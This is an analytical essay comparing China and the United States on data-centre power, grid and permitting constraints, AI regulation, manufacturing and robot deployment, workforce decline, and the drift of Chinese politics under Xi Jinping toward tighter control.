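Places that want data centres are becoming harder to find. A May 2026 Gallup survey cited by JPMorganChase found that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. According to research reported by Global Times, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A delayed project may still go ahead or move to another county, so these sums overstate the loss. The Straits Times reports that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing tougher rules for data centres to protect households from rising electricity bills. President Trump ordered faster federal permits in July 2025, but his order does not bind the counties and states that make most of the decisions.

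Companies also have to wait for a grid connection. They have asked American grid operators to connect more than 1,000 GW of data centres, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the operators to serve only about 28% of this. That percentage overstates the shortage, because 28% is still about 280 GW, nearly four times the load Berkeley Lab projects for 2030. Many of the requests must be speculative, or duplicates from developers who have applied in several places.

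Equipment is a harder problem to solve. Waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years, and the United States imports many of its transformers, some from China.

Some developers avoid the grid. Amazon has been developing a data centre at GW Ranch, a site of more than 8,000 acres in Texas with a private 7.65 GW gas plant. Others buy gas turbines or fuel cells, or build next to an existing power station. These arrangements cost more than grid power, and makers of large gas turbines already have years of orders to fill. They also do not strengthen the public grid, so they help AI companies much more than they would help a country that needed to power millions of robots.

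### Where Chinese rules are strict

China regulates lightly only in some fields.

| Field | China | United States | Fewer obstacles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines and building sites | Governments decide and residents rarely stop them | Counties, states, federal agencies and courts can each cause delay | China |
| Nuclear plants | The cabinet has recently approved about ten reactors a year | The last new plant opened seven years late | China |
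| Driverless taxis | Permits city by city, under national rules | Rules differ by state and are light in Texas and Arizona | Neither clearly |
| Drones | Early approval for favoured companies, tight limits on private flights | Slow approval of new uses, easier private flying | Depends on the user |
| Public chatbots | Registration and censorship tests before launch | No federal licence | United States |
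| Data | Security reviews before companies export important data | No general federal privacy law | United States |

Nuclear power is the clearest case of China building faster than the United States. The first reactor at Zhangzhou, in Fujian province, took a little over five years from the start of construction to commercial operation, while the two newest reactors in the US state of Georgia each took more than ten. But China is cautious about nuclear power too. It has approved no inland nuclear power stations since the Fukushima accident in 2011, and protesters persuaded local governments to drop a uranium-processing plant in Guangdong in 2013 and to suspend plans for a fuel-reprocessing plant in Jiangsu in 2016.

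The official nuclear target also looks ambitious. Xinhua's *China targets 50-pct non-fossil power generation by 2030* (2026) gives it as about 110 GW of capacity by 2030, up from 62 GW. China had 33 reactors under construction in late 2025. At a little over 1 GW each, they would not be enough to meet the target even if all finished on time.

Drones are one example of how approval in China can depend on who applies. In 2023 China's aviation regulator certified a pilotless passenger aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang, before any American rival had such approval. Hobbyists in Beijing, however, need permission for any outdoor drone flight.

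China's rules are strictest for generative AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, whereas an American company can release one without federal approval. Under China's official testing standard, developers have been expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of those it should not answer. They may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

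These rules would probably do little to slow a Chinese industrial boom, because they exempt AI that companies use internally or for research. A steelmaker, for example, can use an unregistered model to run its furnaces. The burden falls on consumer products and on services that handle news or politics.

### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang, who expects China to do better once compute is no longer scarce, explains this pattern in his book *Breakneck* (2025) by describing China as an engineering state and the United States as a lawyerly society. All nine men on the Communist Party's top committee in 2002 had trained as engineers, and such leaders tend to try to solve social problems by building. American leaders have more often trained as lawyers, who are good at protecting people from the government and also at stopping projects.

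Wang also sees drawbacks in China's rule by engineers. They tried to control people's lives through the one-child policy and the long Covid lockdowns, and nobody in China could sue to stop them. He would like the United States to become about 20% more engineering-minded and China 50% more lawyerly.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged the theory in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*, recorded in October 2025. He suggested that income might explain most of the difference, since the United States also built quickly in the 1950s, when it was poorer and had a smaller service sector. He also pointed out that Taiwan and Singapore built excellent infrastructure under leaders who were lawyers, and that the United States was well ahead of China in building data centres.

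Wang agreed about data centres but replied that the United States had not built enough power stations for them. He said China was on course to install about 300 GW of solar in 2025, compared with 30 GW in the United States. *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025*, from the trade association SEIA, put the final American figure at 43 GW. Wang also argued that China had built much more than its East Asian neighbours because the party rewards officials for building. This is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from leaders' training to officials' incentives.

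The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the 2040s. If China builds fast because it is at an earlier stage of development, it should slow down as it gets richer and homeowners with more to lose object more. If it builds fast because of the party's incentives, it could continue for as long as the party keeps them in place. Japan and South Korea slowed as they grew rich, but they are only a partial guide because neither had a ruling party with as much control over land and banks as China's.

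### Empty data centres and local debt

The same incentives can produce data centres that aren't needed. After ChatGPT's success, Chinese local governments and companies with no experience of AI announced hundreds of them. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, as much as 80% of the new computing capacity stood idle. Many were in remote western areas with cheap power, which are fine for training models but less suitable for giving quick replies to users in Shanghai. Some had chips too weak or too badly connected to train large models.

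Demand has grown much since then, and Chinese companies' efforts to rent good chips abroad suggest that the good chips at home are in use. Beijing has also tried to link scattered data centres into a national network so that their spare capacity can be sold. But building an unused data centre is a worse mistake than building an unused motorway, because the chips become obsolete within a few years.

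Local governments often borrow to pay for such projects. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province that became an early data-centre hub, also built some of the world's highest bridges and many airports. In 2023 a research institute of its provincial government wrote that Guizhou could not solve its debt problem by itself. The next year Beijing let local governments across the country refinance 10 trillion yuan of hidden debts, or about $1.4 trillion, on easier terms. The central government can still pay for power lines, since it can borrow much more cheaply, but because of these debts China cannot count on provinces to finance another building boom on the scale of the last one.

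### Whether electricity will limit the United States

OpenAI warns that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership in AI, though it has an interest in saying so because it wants faster permits for its own data centres. Epoch AI has argued that people overstate the problem. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and electricity only a small part, so a company can pay well above the usual price for power and still make money. It can therefore afford gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, or other sources that would be too expensive for an aluminium smelter.

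Existing power stations also have spare capacity outside a few hours of peak demand. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new load without new power stations if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the busiest times. That is more than the entire increase Berkeley Lab projects by 2030. However, the estimate covers only generation, and a particular site may still lack a power line to supply it.

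Chips limit China much more than electricity does. Plentiful power makes up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but China still has too few of them. Even if each of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, together they would draw only 3 GW. At its 2025 pace, China adds that much average output in about two weeks. The gas plant at GW Ranch could power twice as many chips.

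The official projection for 2030 implies that China's computing load will grow by about 14 GW a year, nearly five times what Huawei's 2026 chip output would draw. Ordinary computing and other companies' chips account for some of the difference, but the projection still seems to depend on Chinese data centres getting many more chips than Huawei can make today.

An industrial explosion would strain the American electricity system far more than data centres do. To double electricity generation in four years, as in Damon Binder's estimate, China would have to add generation at about six times its own rate since 2019, and the United States at about 30 times its own.

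## Factories, robots and a shrinking workforce

China's factories produce about twice as much as America's by one common measure and almost three times as much by another. The long-run case for China depends on this lead, because an industrial explosion would start with the factories each country already had. Sceptics reply that China's workforce is shrinking, but robots might solve that problem.

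### How large the manufacturing lead is

Economists usually compare value added, which is what factories sell minus what they buy from other firms. *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a Xinhua commentary, puts China's share of world manufacturing value added at nearly 30% in 2025. World Bank figures in IBTimes UK's *China Tightens Its Grip on Global Manufacturing* are slightly lower. Sci-Tech Today's *Manufacturing Statistics By Market Size And Trends (2026)* (2026) also includes an estimate from NIST, the American standards agency. The National Academies, which advise the US government, instead use gross output, which includes everything factories sell. A sheet of steel therefore counts once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car.

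| Measure | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, World Bank | 28% | about 17% | 1.6 times |
| Value added, NIST, 2024 | 30.2% | 15.2% | 2 times |
| Gross output | about 35% | 12% | 2.9 times |

The choice of measure matters for the race between AI and industry because, if factories double every year, a threefold lead amounts to a 19-month head start and a twofold lead to 12 months. All three measures use prices, and Chinese goods are cheap, so they understate how much China physically produces. Its physical lead is much larger in some of the heavy industries that an automated economy would need most, such as steel, where China makes about twelve times as much as the United States.

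China's share of world manufacturing may have stopped rising. The Chinese government expected the country to account for just over 30% of the growth in world manufacturing between 2021 and 2025, which would barely raise its share, already nearly 30%. ITIF (2025), an American think tank that campaigns for more industrial policy, cites a United Nations projection in which China's share reaches 45% by 2030 and the American share falls to 11%. The figure for China looks much too high.

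China produces nearly a quarter of global output in advanced industries, according to ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026). This is lower than its share of all manufacturing partly because ITIF's index includes software and information services, where the United States is strong. Together with its allies, the eurozone and Japan, the United States produces about 37% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with China's 28%, according to World Bank figures.

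### Ships, drones, batteries and magnets

China's lead is largest in several products needed to fight a war or build robots. Its shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial tonnage. CSIS calculated that one Chinese state-owned company built more in 2024 than all American yards had built since the Second World War. China also makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. DJI, a Shenzhen company, sells most of the world's small civilian drones, and Russia and Ukraine both build their military drones largely from Chinese parts.

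Rare earths give Beijing its strongest hold over other countries' factories. These are 17 metals, several of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and robot joints. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals takes hundreds of chemical steps and produces toxic waste. China spent decades getting good at it while other countries closed their plants. The International Energy Agency estimates that China mines about 60% of the world's magnet metals, refines 91% of them and makes 94% of the magnets.

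In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to stop a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets, and Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. China announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them as part of a trade truce. The United States has since paid for new mines and magnet factories, but the largest of these projects will make only a few per cent of what China makes. Replacing most Chinese supply would probably take five to ten years, so the controls are very useful to China if transformative AI arrives around 2030, but much less so if it arrives in the 2040s.

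China has its own weak points. It still buys many of its best machine tools, and its most precise robot gears and controllers, from Japan and Germany. Its new airliner, the C919, uses American-French engines, and the US government suspended exports of them for several weeks in 2025. China also imports over 70% of its oil and most of its iron ore, largely by sea. Airbus still designs the aircraft built on its second assembly line in Tianjin, which opened in October 2025, although Lyu and Chen present the line as a sign of China's industrial strength.

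### Robots in use

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of these are mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
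| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). The federation assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so adding the robots installed in 2025 and subtracting the roughly 37,000 installed in 2013 gives about 2.34 million, nearly half of the world's 5 million. China's stock is therefore growing by about 16% a year. At that rate it would double in a little under five years, compared with the one year that Davidson and Hadshar think possible with plenty of AI. The industry is preparing for much slower growth than that. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports a forecast that yearly sales in China will grow by 5–10% through 2029.

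China has so many robots partly because it has so many factories. It has roughly 120 million manufacturing workers, and in 2024 it had about 170 robots for every 10,000 of them. The International Federation of Robotics puts the figure at 267 for Western Europe and 204 for North America. So China still has a lot of work it could automate with ordinary machines.

Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57% the year before. Foreign suppliers' installations rose by 27%, almost twice as fast as Chinese suppliers'. One year of data is weak evidence of a trend, but Chinese makers have not yet pushed their Japanese and European competitors out of China.

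Humanoid robots are still a very small business. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, with two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, accounting for around 70%. Tesla and its American rival Figure shipped about 150 each. Most humanoids went to laboratories, universities and shows, or to centres where people steer them through tasks to collect training data. UBTech, which sells humanoids to car factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its model was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at a few tasks such as stacking boxes. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that the efficiency of humanoids in real workplaces is still unproven. China's lead is in making humanoid bodies cheaply, which will matter a great deal if somebody develops AI that can run them.

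### Whether factories make the AI better

The USCC paper *Two Loops* argues that China's open models and its factories improve each other. In the first loop, Chinese companies publish models, developers adapt them, and the companies learn from each other's versions and publish better ones. The evidence for this loop is good. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were Chinese, and developers had uploaded more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

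The second loop runs through the physical economy:

1. A factory takes an open model and trains it further on its own data, such as pictures of faulty parts.
2. It runs the model on the production line, which yields more data.
3. Those data improve the next version, and more factories find it worth using.

Most of this work needs only small models, so American controls on advanced chips would hardly slow it. The commission cites Nvidia researchers who think small models can do most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones.

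The evidence for the second loop is thin. The paper's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI checks quality with high-definition cameras. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. If 56,000 factories each saved that much, they would save about $8 billion a year in total, less than 0.2% of China's manufacturing value added. The example also covers only the first two steps of the loop, because the paper does not show that the factory's data improved a model anyone else used. AgiBot and Fourier, another robot maker, have published training data, and a Shanghai laboratory has adapted a small Qwen model to control robots. These examples show that some companies share data and that open models help robot researchers, but not that each round of use produces a better model.

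The loop may also run slowly, because factories have little reason to give rivals their data, and pictures of scratched phone cases won't help train a robot to weld ships. Tang Jie of Z.ai complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were scattered. Beijing is trying to fix this by funding shared datasets and letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts.

The idea that China's factories could give it an advantage in training data is more convincing for robots than for other AI, because the internet contains so little data on how to handle objects. In late 2025 the American start-up Generalist reported that its robot model improved predictably as it trained on more data, up to 270,000 hours. If that pattern holds, a country with millions of robots and workers to record could gain a real advantage. But Generalist paid to collect its data in homes and workplaces around the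 world, so a rival with money may not need China's factories.

### AI Plus on paper and in practice

The AI Plus programme calls for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The State Council did not define adoption, so officials could meet the first two targets by counting everyone with a new phone. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing is more concrete, with targets of 1,000 industrial agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027.

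Estimates of how many people in China use generative AI differ widely. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. Microsoft, whose figures the commission cites, put adoption at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States in the second half of that year. Microsoft's coverage of China was weaker and probably misses many people who use AI inside Chinese apps, while the official count includes people who hardly use it.

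Neither figure measures how much factories use AI. *China continues to strengthen, expand advanced manufacturing* (Jin, 2026), a People's Daily article, gives official counts of over 56,000 "basic-level" smart factories, over 9,000 "advanced-level" ones, more than 500 "excellence-level" ones and 15 "flagship" ones. Fewer than 1% of these smart factories have reached the top two levels. Local officials like to have smart factories to report, so the lower levels may include many plants with little more than networked machines. The evidence so far does not settle whether the party is good at organising adoption, as Dan Wang argues, or bad at it, as Jeffrey Ding argues.

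### The case that China has peaked

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, American political scientists, argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's rise was almost over. They pointed to its shrinking workforce, heavy debts, scarce resources and hostile neighbours, and to a leader who put control ahead of growth. They feared that once China was past its peak, it would be more likely to start a war while it still could.

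The property market has since slumped, largely as predicted. Developers sold about half as much floor space in 2025 as in 2021, and property investment fell by 17% in 2025 alone. Local governments used to pay many of their bills by selling land, so the slump made their debts harder to service. The IMF's broad measure of government debt, which includes companies that borrow on behalf of local governments, is above 120% of GDP. A sudden crisis seems unlikely because China owes most of this debt to its own state-owned banks, but interest payments leave less money for other spending.

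Household consumption in China is about 40% of GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Semafor's *China's birthrate falls to lowest level on record* (2026) describes the social safety net as threadbare, which gives people a reason to save. Factories therefore have to sell abroad what Chinese households do not buy, and in 2025 China's trade surplus in goods reached almost $1.2 trillion. Other countries may not keep accepting surpluses that large for twenty years.

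China's productivity growth has also slowed. World Bank economists estimated that growth from using labour and capital more efficiently fell from 3.5% a year in the decade before 2008 to about 1.5% in the decade after.

Critics of the peak thesis think it relies too much on exchange rates. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about 75% of the size of America's in 2021 to about 65% in 2025. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in *China Is Still Rising* (2024) that the relative decline reflected American inflation and a strong dollar, since China's economy was growing faster in real terms. At purchasing-power parity, China's economy is already about a third larger than America's. Evan Medeiros, who advised Barack Obama on China, argued in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024) that Chinese leaders do not think their country has peaked, which weakens the prediction that they will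 gamble on a war.

Most of these economic problems would matter less in an industrial explosion. Weak consumption would be less of a constraint because robots that build more robots would need few customers. A property slump also frees steel, land and workers for factories. But if AI brings only moderate growth, the problems will last, and the shrinking workforce will be the largest of them.

### How far the workforce will fall

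China recorded 7.93 million births in 2025, the fewest since at least 1949, and its population fell by 3.39 million (The Straits Times, *What China's falling population means for its future*). Old people now outnumber children for the first time (Ganglani, 2026, *China's elderly now outnumber children for the first time*).

China has about 983 million people of working age (15 to 64). *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the United Nations' latest edition, projects about 745 million in 2050 in its medium scenario. Interpolating gives roughly 790 million in 2046, about a fifth fewer than today. This forecast is unusually reliable because everyone who will be over 20 in 2046 has already been born. A baby boom now would mostly add dependent children over that period. If births from 2025 onward were a million a year below the projection, the 2046 figure would be only about seven million lower.

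China's working-age population will shrink faster over time. The Lowy Institute's *China's working age population*, an older series, projects a fall of 0.4% a year in the late 2020s and 1.2% a year in the late 2030s. Much larger losses come after 2046. Sun reports that the UN expects China to have 786 million fewer people by 2100.

China now has 4.4 times as many working-age people as the United States and will still have more than three times as many in 2050, according to Weinberg's *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*. Weinberg thinks China's economy could therefore be far larger than America's if the two countries had equally good technology. That would require a lot of catching up, since China's output per working-age person is only about 15% of the American level at market exchange rates, or 30% at purchasing-power parity.

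### What it would take to replace the workers

If the workforce falls by a fifth, each remaining worker must produce about 24% more by 2046 to offset the loss, or 1% more a year. The economist George Magnus likewise says, in a report reprinted by Northeast Herald, that when the working-age population shrinks, economic growth falls by an equal amount. To keep its present size relative to an American economy growing at 2% a year, China would need annual productivity growth of about 3%. At 3.5%, its economy would rise from 65% to about 72% of America's by 2046. At 2.5%, it would fall to about 59%. Without much help from AI, China's economy may well be near its peak relative to America's, but half a percentage point of annual productivity growth either way would decide whether it is.

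The number of robots China would need to make up for its shrinking workforce depends on how much work each can do. China has about 730 million workers. If its working-age population fell by a fifth and the same share of people worked, it would have about 145 million fewer. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that each industrial robot in the United States had replaced about 3.3 workers.

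| Assumption | Workers replaced by each robot | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that works one shift as well as a person | 1 | 145 million |
| American industrial robots in the past | 3.3 | 44 million |
| Davidson and Hadshar's robot, twice as productive and working day and night | 6 | 24 million |

In the middle row of the table, China would need about 46 million industrial robots in 2046, including those it has now. If yearly installations kept growing at the forecast 5–10%, it would have only 9 to 20 million by then, enough to replace between a sixth and two-fifths of the missing workers. To reach 46 million, installations would have to grow by about 16% a year, to between 7 and 8 million robots in 2046. China already makes over 30 million motor vehicles a year, so this is well within its reach.

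Making the robots is therefore easier than getting them to do the work. Today's robot arms could not do most of these jobs, because fewer than one Chinese worker in five works in manufacturing and many of the retiring workers are farmers, builders, drivers and shop assistants. Retirees also need care, which is among the hardest work to automate. The middle row depends on AI making robots useful in almost every kind of work.

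China has other ways to close the gap. It is gradually raising its retirement ages by up to five years. Each year of age near retirement has about 20 million people, so if they all worked three years longer, and half would otherwise have stopped, China would gain 30 million workers, a fifth of the shortfall. About 160 million people still work on farms, many of which are inefficient, so some of these workers could move to other jobs. Young workers have also spent far longer at school than the people they replace. Ageing alone is therefore very unlikely to make output collapse.

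If AI could do nearly all physical and mental work, a shrinking workforce would no longer limit China's economy. But China would also lose the advantage of having three or four times as many workers as the United States, and its position would depend on its factories, energy, chips and AI. The pension system would need a new source of money because fewer workers would be paying contributions, though a much richer state could tax the robots' owners.

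### Ageing rivals

The same robots would help Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose workforces are also shrinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2022) found that ageing explained about 35% of the difference between countries in robot use, since firms that cannot find workers have more reason to buy machines. South Korea already uses more robots per factory worker than any other large economy.

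Lately, though, China's ageing rivals have been buying fewer robots. Installations fell by 11% in the European Union and 19% in Japan in 2025, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). Weak demand from carmakers explains part of this, and the federation expects South Korean purchases to recover from 2027. If robots made workers plentiful everywhere, the country that had been losing workers fastest would gain most relative to the others. Among the large economies, that would be Japan or South Korea in the 2020s and increasingly China by the 2040s. The United States would gain less because the UN expects its population to keep growing, mostly through immigration.

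## Whether China is already moving towards totalitarian rule

Since Xi Jinping became leader in 2012, the Chinese Communist Party has taken back much of the control over society that it gave up after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but it has not returned to Mao's methods. Scholars disagree about whether China is becoming totalitarian again, never stopped being totalitarian, or is an authoritarian state with an unusually powerful leader.

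### Mao's China, 2005 and today

The six criteria in the table come mostly from Linz and from the older list by Friedrich and Brzezinski.

| Criterion | Mao's China, 1966–1976 | About 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Mao Zedong Thought governs work, art and family life | Marxism in name, economic growth in practice | Xi Jinping Thought compulsory in education, little sign of belief |
| Mass mobilisation | Campaigns that nobody could sit out | Rare | Rare, except during the pandemic |
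| Single leader | Mao, with an enormous cult | Hu Jintao, one of nine top leaders | Xi, with no fixed end to his rule and a smaller cult |
| Independent groups | None | Some charities, rights lawyers, churches and newspapers | Charities that provide services, hardly any that campaign |
| Economy | State and communes own almost everything | Large private sector | Large private sector under closer supervision |
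| Private life | Employers assign homes and approve marriages | Free choice of job and spouse, strict birth limits | Similar freedom, looser birth limits, more monitoring |

The leadership has changed most since 2005. Hu shared power with eight colleagues and stepped down after two terms. A party meeting in 2016 named Xi the party's "core", and another in 2021 elevated his doctrines and adopted a new resolution on party history, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum*. In March 2018 the national legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to end the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency has little power of its own, and the party never had a written term limit for its general secretary. But after the vote, officials knew that Xi did not intend to follow the practice of stepping down after two terms, which the Lowy Institute's *The Broken China Dream* calls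 an emerging norm.

Ideology is harder to judge, though the party's doctrine seems to matter mainly for what it forbids. In 2013 a party circular, Document No. 9, warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and independent journalism. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that students at every level now have to study Xi Jinping Thought. Yet even Minxin Pei, a Chinese-American political scientist who thinks China is totalitarian again, describes the party as completely secular and its ideology as bankrupt in Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026).

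China is furthest from totalitarian rule on mobilisation. Mao sent millions of students to the countryside and made factories and villages hold meetings to denounce class enemies. Xi's campaigns are mostly for party members, who have to study his speeches and criticise themselves. The party generally wants everyone else to stay quiet, as in Linz's description of authoritarian rule.

In *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986), the American sociologist Andrew Walder found that workers in Mao-era factories relied on their employer for housing, medical care and scarce goods, and so needed the goodwill of the party activists there. This dependence kept people obedient even without threats. Markets for jobs and homes have since ended most of it. In one respect the state also intrudes less on private life than it did in 2005, when officials enforced the one-child policy with fines and sometimes forced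 abortions. Most couples may now have three children. Xinjiang, where the authorities have interned more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities, is a severe exception.

### What the party has tightened

The party has put pressure on nearly every group that could act independently of it:

- **July 2015:** Police begin a sweep in which they detain or question about 300 rights lawyers and activists. A new National Security Law extends the idea of security to the economy, culture and the internet.
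- **January 2017:** A law puts foreign non-profit organisations under police supervision.
- **June 2020:** Beijing imposes a national security law on Hong Kong.
- **November 2020:** Regulators stop the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, on Xi's personal orders according to Pei. A two-year campaign against large technology companies follows.
- **2023 and 2024:** Revised laws on espionage and state secrets restrict information that the government has not even classified.
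- **2025:** Police raid unregistered churches and arrest dozens of clergy and hundreds of worshippers.

China had at least 50 journalists in prison in December 2025, and the government has closed nearly all the prominent organisations that campaigned on policy, including some that worked on subjects it used to tolerate.

The party has also moved into private companies. Its constitution requires a cell, or branch, wherever at least three party members work. By the party's own count, the share of private firms with a cell rose from 52% at the end of 2015 to 73% two years later. That percentage must leave out most small firms, because China had more than 20 million private companies and fewer than 2 million companies had cells. Some cells take part in decisions about managers and investment, while others do little more than organise study sessions.

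### The purges

Xi has used an anti-corruption campaign to remove rivals and, increasingly, his own allies. The party punished 983,000 people in 2025, almost 1% of its members, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026). Most people the party punishes get a warning or lose their position, whereas in Stalin's terror the police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

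The purge has gone furthest in the army. Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* traces the latest wave to the summer of 2023, when Xi replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Two former defence ministers followed, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, the second most senior general. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. Zhang's father had fought alongside Xi's in the civil war. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's authority as well as of corruption. On 28 August the legislature removed both from the state's top military commission, leaving only Xi and one other of its seven members (AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026)). The party expelled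 them on 21 September (Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026)).

Outsiders are poor judges of what such purges mean. In October 2025, some analysts in Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* were unsure whether Xi or Zhang Youxia had more power in the army. Three months later, Zhang was under investigation. Xi can evidently remove anyone, but he cannot feel very secure if he has to keep removing men he appointed himself.

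### What the indices show

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, the rule of law, and checks on the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives China a score of 0.04 for 2025, which placed it 171st out of 179 countries. V-Dem also compared scores for 2015 and 2025 and did not mark China among the countries that had changed strongly.

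The index may have missed a change in China, whose score was already so close to zero in 2015 that it had little room to fall. The index also measures how democratic a country is, so it cannot separate totalitarian from authoritarian rule. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy without a mass party, scored 0.05, almost the same as China.

Freedom House, an American organisation that gets much of its money from the US government, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. It gave China 15 in its 2017 edition, 10 in 2020 and 9 in every edition since 2021. The total is less useful than the scores that make it up. Myanmar's military government, which was fighting a civil war and which few people would call totalitarian, scored only 7 in the 2025 edition, according to Radio Free Asia's *Freedom on the wane around the world* (2025). China gets −2 out of 40 for political rights, because Freedom House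 deducts three points for its treatment of minority regions, and 11 out of 60 for civil liberties. Six of those 11 points are for movement, property, family life and work, which are roughly the areas where the party has left people alone.

### What the party leaves alone

Private companies produce over 60% of China's output and provide more than 80% of urban jobs, by official estimates. They have no secure protection from the party, and some local governments with budget deficits have extorted money from firms in richer provinces. But private owners still decide most of what their companies make and whom they hire, which nobody could do in Mao's China.

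Chinese travellers made about 155 million trips out of the mainland in 2019, including to Hong Kong and Macau, and nearly all of them came back. The Soviet Union let very few of its citizens leave. But Chinese officials and other public employees face increasingly strict limits on travel, and Uyghurs and Tibetans often cannot get passports.

People also complain, within limits. Freedom House counted nearly 2,500 strikes and other labour protests in 2025, up from about 1,600 in 2024. Most protesters want unpaid wages or redress from a local official, and police quickly stop anyone who tries to organise across workplaces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China* describes an online group of nearly 500 people, mostly liberal scholars, journalists and business owners. Censors had closed it 16 times, and each time its members had reopened it under a new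 name. In another case, county authorities arrested a retired official who had accused the county's party boss of corruption, then dropped the prosecution after a newspaper reported it. These are anecdotes, but under Mao such people would probably have been sent to a labour camp.

Local officials also bargain with Beijing or quietly ignore it. Some provinces, for example, prefer their own coal plants to imported electricity. After 14 years of his campaign, Xi is still frustrated with officials who do not carry out his orders, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

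### Zero-Covid as a test

The party came closest to controlling everyone's daily life between 2020 and 2022, when it tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19. People needed a green code on their phones to enter shops or board trains, and many cities also required a recent negative test. In spring 2022 officials kept most of Shanghai's 25 million residents at home for about two months, and some ran short of food. Neighbourhood committees, party members and volunteers guarded gates, delivered groceries and took people to quarantine centres. China had not seen this kind of mass mobilisation since Mao, and it relied on a huge amount of human labour.

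By 2022 the zero-Covid policy was failing. The Omicron variant spread too fast to contain, testing drained local budgets, and the economy grew by 3% against a target of about 5.5%. On 11 November the government shortened quarantines, but cases kept rising. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, a city that had been under restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some people held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules.

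The timing suggests that the protests mattered, but the virus and the cost would probably have ended the policy within months anyway. The protesters won no right to be heard next time, and police later traced and detained some of them. The government had not prepared for reopening, and too few of the oldest people had enough vaccine doses. The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths by early February 2023, while outside estimates range from one to two million.

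Mao handled failure very differently. During the Great Leap Forward, his 1958 campaign to multiply steel and grain output, he purged the defence minister for criticising it, and officials went on taking grain from starving villages. More than 30 million people died in the famine. Xi's government persisted with zero-Covid for most of a year while the policy was failing, but gave it up within two weeks of the first large protests. The party can therefore still impose something close to total control, but in 2022 it could not sustain it.

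### What to call it

Pei argues that Mao's successors kept the institutions of totalitarian rule but suspended its practices. The party still controlled the army, the courts and every important appointment, so Xi only had to start using that power again. Pei's checklist for a totalitarian regime closely resembles Friedrich and Brzezinski's, with a personality cult added, and he says China meets "at least four or five" of its conditions. That count seems too high, because he also calls the ideology bankrupt and describes state control of the economy as only attempted. In his January 2020 essay *China*, Pei still used the term "hard authoritarianism".

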